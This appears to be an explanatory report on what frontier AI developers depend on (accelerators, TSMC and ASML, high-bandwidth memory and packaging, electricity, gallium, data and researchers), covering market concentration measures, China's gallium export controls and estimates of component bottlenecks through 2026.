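# What frontier AI developers depend on: chips, computing power, electricity, data and researchers

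## What frontier AI developers make and what they buy

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. These companies write the software that trains their models, and they own the finished models, which customers pay to use. They buy, rent or recruit nearly everything else. One company, based in Taiwan, makes almost all of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the computers they use.

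*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced who supplies whom, using an automated search that gathered more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. It found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after dropping those that hardly appear. The count includes customers, investors and regulators as well as suppliers, so it overstates what any one developer relies on, but it gives an idea of how little of the work a single company does alone.

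### Training a model and running it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection inside a network, and together they determine what text the model produces in response to other text. To train the model, the developer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and has a program shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this process an enormous number of times.

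The stages of developing a model require different resources. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and audio through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the general model useful. People write good answers or grade the model's attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the grading. Post-training takes less computation than pre-training but much more human labour, although machine-written examples have begun to replace some of that labour.

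In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run took about 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, this would take about 400 million years. The estimate covers only the final run, and companies use far more computing power on experiments, dead ends and models they never release.

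Running the finished model is a separate job, which engineers call inference. A user's question passes through the network and produces an answer, without changing the weights. Ostrovsky's figure for one reply is roughly 100 trillion calculations, so a final training run involves about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. Inference still takes a large share of computing power, because ChatGPT alone has around a billion weekly users and newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. A developer that runs short of machines has to choose between developing its next model and serving the users whose revenue funds that work.

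### One answer, followed back to the mine

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours of energy to answer a hundred-word question, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. This is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, but producing the answer requires a great deal of existing equipment.

The question goes to a cluster, a group of accelerators wired together closely enough to work as one machine. An accelerator is a chip built to do the many simple multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models, all at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs. Google's are called TPUs, and Amazon's are called Trainium.

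The cluster that runs a chatbot can be almost anywhere. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Training is easier to disrupt, because thousands of accelerators may run together for months and, as Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) ("China's great AI migration") explains, the loss of a single one can stop the job. Engineers therefore periodically save a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights and the training program's state, from which they can restart.

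Clusters sit in data centres, which are groups of buildings that hold computers and the equipment to power and cool them. An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in using much more electricity in the same space. Nvidia's standard cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet of ordinary servers. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips.

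All this often belongs to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. The largest, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (those three plus Meta and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. All except Meta rent part of it to others.

Data centres get their electricity from the public grid, from an on-site power plant that usually burns natural gas, or from both. They keep diesel generators for emergencies. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its accelerators alone, because the rest of each server, the network and the cooling also use power.

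Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. For nearly all the leading AI chips, the foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Huawei is a notable exception, with a separate manufacturing chain for its accelerators because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

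An accelerator combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The memory is the most expensive component in the package. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC for assembly. Manufacturers print the finest patterns on a chip using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines for this, which weigh about 165 tons each.

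Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the inputs back to gallium, a metal that refiners recover as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium. Electricity also depends on extracted materials, whatever its source. A gas turbine burns natural gas, a solar panel contains refined silicon and silver, and a wind turbine needs copper and, in some designs, rare-earth magnets. Akimitsu's main finding is that the choice of suppliers narrows further up the supply chain, from a dozen competing model providers to a single firm or country.

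Cen and colleagues call an organisation upstream of another if it provides something that the other's AI work materially needs, and downstream if it receives such a thing. By that definition, the links form a network with loops, so the word "chain" is slightly inaccurate. For example, users' conversations can become training material for the next model. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found a tighter loop in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, compete with it, have invested in it and use its models as customers, so it is hard to say which of the companies is upstream.

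### Data, people and money

Besides an equipped data centre, a developer needs text to train a language model. According to Ostrovsky, a modern model requires a significant share of everything written on the internet. After the text is collected, developers and the data workers they hire remove duplicates and harmful material, then convert the rest into a form that the training software can read.

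Post-training requires examples and judgements that people produce for the purpose, which are harder to get from the internet. Finding an existing worked solution to a hard problem in law or chemistry is cheaper than paying a lawyer or a chemist to write one. Developers buy much of this work from specialist firms, and Cen and colleagues name Scale AI and Mercor as two of them.

Researchers decide what to try next and, unlike the other inputs, they can resign. Most computing power for research is used for experiments rather than final training runs, so researchers' judgement about which experiments to run affects how much a developer gets out of it.

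Capital differs from the other inputs because developers use it to pay for them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time account for 54 to 62 per cent of all spending at the leading AI companies with a known breakdown. But capital is useful only when there is enough supply to buy, and the leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

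### What stays in-house

A developer makes four things itself. The first is its algorithms, which include the design of the network, the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the choice of what to reward. Most leading models are variations on one published design, the transformer, so a developer's secrets are in its variations.

The code that carries out the training recipe has to spread one job over tens of thousands of accelerators and recover when some of them fail, which is harder when the accelerators come from different designers. Anthropic has written software that assigns its work among Trainium chips, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reported that Anthropic told investors the software took years of heavy spending, and that it lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. Such software lets a developer move from one accelerator to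 another, but it doesn't help much if the shortage is at the foundry that makes all of them.

The weights are the most valuable result, and they are just a file that a developer can copy at almost no cost. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. If a supplier stops serving a developer, the developer still has the weights, provided that it has kept a copy elsewhere. But when a developer rents its computers, the working copies are on machines that another company owns.

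The developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, content filters, web access and a programming interface that lets other companies send requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that uses the model GPT-5.

All four are information, so they are cheap to store and move, and a developer would still have them after losing any supplier on the list. But they can't be used without accelerators and electricity.

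### Owners, renters and the Chinese developers

The American developers differ most visibly in who owns the computers they use. Google owns more AI computing power than anyone, roughly a quarter of the world's total, most of it in TPUs of its own design. It divides this capacity among its laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Meta also owns large data centres, which it fills mainly with Nvidia GPUs, and rents some extra capacity. SpaceX acquired the developer xAI, which owned most of the computers it used, and now rents out part of its capacity, including to Google.

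OpenAI rents computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller AI cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has begun to lease data centres that partners will set up and run for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use large amounts of computing power despite renting it. Epoch AI, which measures computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million. The uncertainty is wide enough that the order could be reversed. Anthropic had the use of about 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceX's about 600,000. OpenAI, which owned almost no computing power, was thus roughly level with the laboratory inside Google, the largest owner. However, renters don't have the final say over who gets computing power in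 a shortage, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may put their own needs first.

Chinese developers have difficulty getting access to accelerators. US export controls limit which ones they may buy, and in November 2026 the US government extended the restrictions to accelerators they use remotely in other countries, according to Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*. DeepSeek trains its models inside China and has adapted them to Huawei's accelerators. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, looked worldwide for accelerators to rent and has reportedly given up a lease in Indonesia, according to Huxiu. Alibaba has warned of delays and possible cuts to its expansion plans, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*.

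In November, according to reports that Lim cites, DeepSeek responded to a shortage of computing power by capping daily use for people who do not pay and cutting off long conversations, which use the most. A developer short of accelerators can keep its service running for a while by rationing them in this way, but it is much less clear what it would do without a foundry, a grid connection, new data or half of its researchers.

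## What it means to depend on a supplier

If a developer's foundry stopped work tomorrow, the developer could keep using the accelerators it already has. If its data centre lost grid power, it could keep running only as long as its generators and their fuel lasted. One simple way to compare these losses is to define a buyer's dependence on a supplier as the output the buyer would lose over a stated period if the supplier vanished, after the buyer had done its best to find substitutes.

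How much a developer loses when a supplier fails depends heavily on the period measured. Suppose a developer rents 40 per cent of its computing power from a cloud provider that goes out of business, and needs three months to find the same capacity elsewhere. It loses 40 per cent of its computing power over those three months, but only 10 per cent over a full year. The loss also depends on which output is measured. A developer that cancels experiments to keep serving its paying users loses little revenue this year, but may have a worse model next year.

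The US Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) gives an estimate of this kind for gallium and for germanium, a metal used in optical fibres and infrared lenses. It modelled a year in which China exported neither metal. China made more than 90 per cent of the world's newly refined gallium but kept most of it at home, and the model let other countries draw on stocks and spare capacity. In this scenario, gallium supply outside China fell by 39.5 per cent, and the US economy lost $3.1 billion, or about 0.013 per cent of GDP. Under other assumptions the loss ranged from $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion.

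Germanium supply outside China fell by only 5.5 per cent, largely because existing stocks could make up for more than half of China's exports. The US military had a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium, according to a 2023 news report cited by the United Nations University. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to what its buyers would lose.

### Cost, concentration, bottlenecks and leverage

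Cost share is one of several terms that people often use as if they meant dependence. It is the fraction of a product's cost that goes on one input. A developer could spend half its budget on Nvidia servers at one cloud provider and still depend only slightly on that provider, if other providers had the same servers available. It could also depend heavily on a part that costs almost nothing.

Market concentration describes how few suppliers share a market. Electricity generation isn't concentrated in this sense because many companies do it, but a data centre can't easily switch to a different grid. New power plants can't quickly relieve a shortage either. Akimitsu reports that a typical plant waits about five years in the interconnection queue, the list of projects seeking permission to connect to the grid.

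A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output now. A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that losing one would halt production or cut it sharply. EUV lithography machines are a chokepoint as long as only ASML makes them, but they are a bottleneck only when having more of them would let foundries make more chips. Electricity can be a bottleneck without being a chokepoint. The bottleneck can also change, since a developer that gets enough accelerators may then lack data centers with enough power to run them.

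Leverage is a supplier's ability to get something from a buyer by threatening to withhold the input. A data centre may depend completely on the local electricity company, but if that company has a legal duty to serve its customers, it can't cut off the data centre's power to get what it wants.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, one squares each supplier's share of the market, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

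HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. Squaring gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones, and a monopoly scores 10,000. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, and Akimitsu puts the largest company's share at about 57 per cent and the index at 4,174. This implies shares of about 22 and 21 per cent for the other two, since 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is 2.4 here.

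Akimitsu applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. In the table below, advanced packaging means joining the processor and memory into one accelerator. The last column follows from the index.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
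| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Copper mining | 23% (Chile) | 1,206 | 8.3 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

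The figure for models is the least reliable because it comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models. About two-thirds of that traffic went to Chinese models. Most people who use ChatGPT go to it directly, so an index of all use would probably be higher. The cloud figure is also a stand-in, because it measures revenue from all kinds of cloud services. Akimitsu, the paper's only author, took some shares, including Taiwan's 92 per cent of the most advanced chip manufacturing, from a report published in 2021.

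Another difficulty is that Akimitsu counts companies for chips and countries for minerals. For frontier models, counting by company gives an index of about 490, while counting by country gives more than 5,000. Country is still a sensible unit for gallium, because an export ban binds all Chinese refiners, even though they may compete with one another.

None of this affects the contrast between models and the main steps in making a chip, because Akimitsu counts companies throughout and the gap is very large. The wider claim that concentration rises towards the raw materials holds less well, since copper mining is at the very start of the chain and is about as dispersed as the use of models.

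### Why gallium's price hardly matters

A supplier with few competitors can raise its price. How much this hurts depends on the cost share. Write C for the cost of making one unit of a product, p for the price of an input and θ for the input's share of C. Then, for small changes,

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

When an input's price changes by a small percentage, unit cost changes by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If an input accounts for 5 per cent of the cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price adds 0.05 per cent to the total.

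For large price changes, the simplest assumption is that the manufacturer needs the same amount of the input whatever it costs (fixed proportions). The total cost then rises by the input's share of the cost, θ, times the proportional increase in its price. If an input makes up 0.1 per cent of the cost and its price goes up tenfold, an increase of 900 per cent, the product costs only 0.9 per cent more. If an input makes up two-thirds of the cost and its price doubles, the product costs about 67 per cent more. The increase is smaller if the manufacturer can use less of the input. Memory makers can therefore substantially raise the cost of an accelerator by raising their prices, because high-bandwidth memory is its most expensive component.

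Gallium is at the other extreme. Akimitsu calls its share of a chip's cost negligible but gives no figure. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a USGS market summary, estimates that American companies used 19,000 kilograms in 2025, when importers paid an average of $580 per kilogram. At that price, the whole country's supply cost about $11 million. Even at ten times the price, the bill would be small for the chip industry.

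A shortage can do more harm than a price rise, because a manufacturer that can't get a metal can't make the parts that need it. In USGS's model of a year without Chinese gallium, higher prices caused only 6.1 per cent of the damage to the US economy. The rest came from goods that companies could no longer make.

AI accelerators use silicon processors, so a gallium shortage would affect AI mostly through other components. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in products such as data-centre power electronics and laser diodes. Silicon can replace these compounds in some uses, but it usually performs worse. USGS's estimate covers the whole economy, and the share of the loss that would fall on AI developers is unknown.

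### China's gallium controls

In July 2023 the Chinese government announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August and would have to say who would use the metals. On 3 December 2024 it banned their export to the United States in principle. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) concludes that this first wave of controls was mainly a response to American restrictions on semiconductors and advanced computing.

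China suspended the ban in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, but kept the licensing rules. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. Exports to American military users are still illegal, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

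The suspension brought little relief, at least at first. Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, found that China's exports of unwrought gallium to all countries fell by 94 per cent in 2025 and had not recovered by spring 2026. Prices outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April, while prices inside China held steady. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it had received no permits to ship them to the United States.

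Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, nevertheless judge the controls a failure, because American consumption did not fall. Schnebele's figures also show no fall, with reported consumption at 18,700 kilograms in 2024 and 19,000 in 2025. American companies bought more metal from other countries and made more of their own wafers. Some Chinese suppliers also smuggled gallium out by mislabelling it.

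That is a much milder outcome than USGS's model would suggest for a year in which Chinese exports nearly stopped. But steady consumption doesn't prove that nothing was lost, since companies might have used more gallium if they could have got it. Hart and Funaiole point out that the other countries mostly sell gallium that originally came from China and was recovered from manufacturing scrap, so recycling can't replace Chinese production for long. The record price in 2026 suggests that supply was still getting tighter.

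Western refineries could produce more gallium. They process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between aluminium ore and the metal, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. According to Akimitsu, they would need extra equipment but no new mines. The same is partly true of graphite and cobalt. China processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite but has only 32 per cent of the reserves, and it refines 79 per cent of the cobalt with almost no cobalt ore of its own.

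Refining capacity still takes time and money to build. Hart and Funaiole expect new gallium projects to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest. China also has enough spare capacity to undercut these projects on price. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016, when cheaper Chinese metal was available.

### Mapping who supplies whom

The index describes one market at a time and does not show which companies buy from which. The network map by Cen and colleagues shows some of these links. They started with 36 organisations that make large models. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, their program searched Google for each name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language model then read the pages and recorded who supplied, funded, owned or regulated whom. The researchers checked 50 of these records by hand. They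 confirmed 45, could not check four, and found one error, a deal recorded as planned that was already in force.

SpringRank, a method for finding out who is upstream, tries to place every supplier one step above its buyers. It ranked TSMC first, followed by Groq, which designs chips; Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out computing power; and Broadcom, which helps other companies design chips. Government agencies and large corporate customers were at the bottom.

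ASML is missing from the top six, even though TSMC can't print its most advanced chips without ASML's machines. This is probably because the search began with model developers, and news about them seldom mentions a company several steps further up the supply chain. The map also relies on public documents in English, so it probably misses much of the Chinese supply chain and all confidential contracts.

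A deeper limit on using the map to measure dependence is that it counts reported relationships, so a minor partnership can weigh as much as a contract for most of a company's chips. By this count, computing and hardware look about as concentrated as a market with 18 equal organisations, compared with 1.2 for packaging in Akimitsu's table. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. The map helps identify which companies to ask about, but working out what a buyer would lose requires knowing volumes, stocks and alternatives.

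### When dependence gives a supplier leverage

A supplier has leverage when the buyer needs the input, can't replace it in time, and knows that the supplier can bear to withhold it. The last condition explains much of why gallium is attractive as a means of pressure. China's net gallium exports in 2022 were 159 tonnes, worth roughly $70 million at the average price American importers paid that year. Withholding them would cost China very little, while the estimated loss to the United States alone is more than forty times that income.

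TSMC is in a very different position. Its customers badly need its chips, but it has built expensive factories to serve them and would lose much of its income if it stopped supplying them. Suppliers have often invested in their buyers as well, so cutting a buyer off would damage that investment. Cen and colleagues list ASML's €1.3 billion investment in the French developer Mistral, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which has committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

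A concentrated market doesn't always give suppliers power over buyers. Akimitsu accepts that a supplier with a large share may be unable to raise its price if competitors can enter easily or the buyer is also powerful. Kumar and Kotasthane add that it matters why there are so few suppliers. China dominates gallium because its gallium is cheap, so a long period of high prices will bring in competitors. Higher prices would not do so quickly in EUV lithography, because only ASML can make the machines.

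I would be a mistake to ignore market shares, though.

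## How AI chips are made, and by whom

TSMC's large share of chip manufacturing matters largely because its customers can't quickly move their orders to another foundry. Making an accelerator involves several steps that only one or a few companies can do well. One example is Nvidia's B300, which made up 63 per cent of the company's accelerator sales by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It contains two large processor dies (pieces of silicon that each carry a circuit) and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

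### The design and the blank wafer

Nvidia's engineers describe the processor in code. Design software translates the code into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them, then checks the layout for errors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of this software. The software uses a rulebook from the foundry that specifies how close two wires may run and how each type of transistor behaves. Every foundry has its own rulebook, so engineers must redo much of the layout before a second foundry can make the same processor.

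The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. The largest makers are two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco. Companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea also sell wafers, so a foundry that lost one supplier could at least ask the others for more.

### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

A foundry builds up a processor in dozens of layers. For each layer it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto the coating, washes part of the coating away, and etches or fills the areas underneath. The finest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

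line width = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and is about 0.3 in a good factory. The best machines before EUV use 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, which gives lines about 12 nanometres wide. (Names such as "3nm" refer to generations of manufacturing technology, not to the size of anything on the chip.) A foundry without EUV can print a layer in several passes, as SMIC does in China, but each extra pass takes time and ruins some chips.

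Light of 13.5 nanometres is hard to produce. Inside the machine, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, each thinner than a human hair. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off EUV light. The German company Trumpf makes the laser.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Zeiss, another German company, makes these mirrors from dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Even so, each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections, about 3 per cent is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), which is why the laser has to be so powerful. The mirrors also have to be very smooth. Zeiss says that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre.

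ASML designs and assembles the machine, but it has only one supplier for the laser, Trumpf, and one for the mirrors, Zeiss. It owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss unit that makes the mirrors. Both suppliers also depend on ASML, because it is the only buyer for these parts.

There is no good public estimate of how long a rival would need to replace ASML. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in mass production in 2019. A newcomer would already know that the method works, but would need to find or create its own equivalents of Zeiss and Trumpf.

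ASML delivered 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 (HardverFokusz.hu 2026, *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében*, "ASML broke a record in the third quarter of 2026"). That is a rate of 68 a year, compared with the 44 listed in its annual report for 2024. The company had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Together, the two increases would add 69 per cent. ASML still expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both years and is considering a larger expansion (Nordqvist 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers already want to place orders for 2030 (Shilov 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

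### From printed wafer to server

A company needs more than the newest machines to be a good foundry. Intel received the first of ASML's newest EUV machines, which have an NA of 0.55, in 2023. According to 张 in *台积电法说会* ("TSMC's earnings call"), TSMC doesn't plan to use them until 2030, when it expects them to be mature and affordable enough for mass production. TSMC still makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives.

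Much of TSMC's advantage is in yield, the fraction of dies that work. Epoch AI assumes that 50 to 85 per cent of dies pass testing at this level of technology, with larger dies failing more often. Suppose a wafer has room for the dies of 30 accelerators, 70 per cent of those dies work, and 95 per cent of the assembled packages work. The wafer produces 30 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 20 accelerators. At a yield of 35 per cent it would produce 10, so the customer would have to pay for twice as many wafers, and use twice as much of the factory's capacity, for the same number of accelerators. A foundry improves its yield mainly by making a lot of chips and finding out what went wrong, which is difficult for a foundry with few customers.

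TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a customer needs about five years to evaluate a foundry's technology, try it on test chips and reach mass production. He said that developing a new generation of technology, building factories for it and increasing output takes five to seven years. These are the best available figures for how long it takes to replace a foundry, though Wei has an obvious interest in making a switch sound difficult. A customer that began working with a second foundry several years ago would need less time.

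Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron stacks the memory chips, twelve high in the B300, and connects them with copper-filled holes through the silicon. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. Samsung has made memory for decades, but it reportedly got Nvidia's approval for its twelve-layer stacks only in 2025, about a year after SK Hynix began mass production. That suggests a delay of about a year even for a company that already has most of the skills. SK Hynix also relies on TSMC for the bottom chip of its newest stacks.

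TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in a process it calls CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Nearly all high-end accelerators use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. An ordinary package can't fit enough connections between them. A failed package usually means throwing away a working processor and expensive memory, so customers are reluctant to try an inexperienced supplier.

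Chips are tested before and after packaging, on machines from a few suppliers, mainly Advantest and Teradyne. Other companies then mount the accelerators on circuit boards and build servers around them. Many of the largest of these companies are Taiwanese, including Hon Hai (also called Foxconn) and Wistron, but they have factories in several countries. Server assembly is probably the easiest of these steps to move.

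### Where the supply went in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI accelerators, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90 per cent of its HBM, measured by value. It estimated that they used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic, which it defined as wafers of the 3nm to 5nm generations.

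None of the companies publishes these shares, so the researchers estimated them in two parts. To estimate the amount used, they calculated the number of accelerators from company revenue and estimated prices, then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. They multiplied this total by the quantity of components each chip needs, allowing for failures.

They estimated the total supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3nm and $17,500 for 5nm, and scaling the result up to include other foundries. For memory, they relied on Micron's statement that the HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so they took year-end figures from trade publications and assumed steady growth in between. Those figures were about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the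 end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

The dates need adjusting too, because an accelerator sold in January contains parts made the previous year. The researchers assumed that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. They compared the chips of 2025 with logic from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and with memory from November 2024 to November 2025. Because many inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation repeatedly with random values from plausible ranges, and reported the median with a 90 per cent interval.

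In a more detailed quarterly version, Epoch AI counted logic wafers when TSMC finishes them, about 10 weeks before sale. It estimated that the four designers accounted for about 90 per cent of HBM, 87 per cent of CoWoS and 10 per cent of advanced logic.

| Component | Four designers' spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 | Share of 2025 supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | about 90% |
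| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | about 87% |
| Advanced logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | about 10% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | not estimated |

The estimates could be wrong, partly because they rely on chip prices, die sizes and yields that come in part from analysts and the press. The first study left out unfinished chips and stored parts belonging to Google and Amazon, which probably makes the shares slightly too low. The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones, because they depend on when Nvidia acquired the parts it held in stock. But the totals agree fairly well with other estimates. The market research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68 per cent, and Epoch AI put it at 69. Epoch AI's quarterly counts of 3nm wafers were 4 to 13 per cent above those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Errors of that size can't explain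 the difference between 90 per cent and 12 per cent.

Accelerator designers' high share of HBM and CoWoS doesn't prove a shortage. Manufacturers produce both almost entirely for AI, so the designers would take most of the output even if there were plenty to spare. The shares are more useful for working out how the designers could get more. To double their use of logic from 12 to 24 per cent of wafers, they would have to outbid phone makers and other customers for about a seventh of the remaining wafers. They already take 90 per cent of the memory, so they couldn't double their use of it without new factories, however much they paid.

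An accelerator needs fixed amounts of all three components, so the scarcest one determines how many a company can make:

accelerators = min(logic ÷ logic per chip, memory ÷ memory per chip, packaging ÷ packaging per chip)

Extra logic wafers add nothing to this total without memory to go with them, so logic wasn't the main bottleneck in 2025. It was still a chokepoint, because losing TSMC would have stopped nearly all production.

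By then the bottleneck had already moved once, from CoWoS packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four designers took 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 per cent for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

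American chip designers' share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose for two reasons. Newer accelerators use much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its earlier H200. US export controls also largely shut out Chinese buyers from December 2024, which left more of the supply for American designers. But there was also a shortage, as SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year.

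### Logic runs short too

Epoch AI's figures imply that foundries produced about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers in 2025, of which 1.4 million were 3nm. Most accelerators still used the 5nm family, but Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3nm. The four designers' processors took about 10 per cent of all advanced logic wafers in 2025. If the designers had made all those processors at 3nm with the same number of wafers, they would have needed about 27 per cent of the 3nm supply. They would also have had to compete with Apple, which probably used more 3nm wafers than the four combined.

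By the middle of 2026 there weren't enough advanced wafers. On TSMC's July call, an analyst said investors assumed that demand for 3nm and newer chips exceeded TSMC's supply by 30 to 50 per cent. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big". Packaging was also scarce again, and Wei said it was limiting customers' growth. In September, 3nm wafers, 2nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply, and Nvidia and Apple had most of the capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027, 박 (2026) reported in October in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* ("TSMC sees no sign of slowing chip demand").

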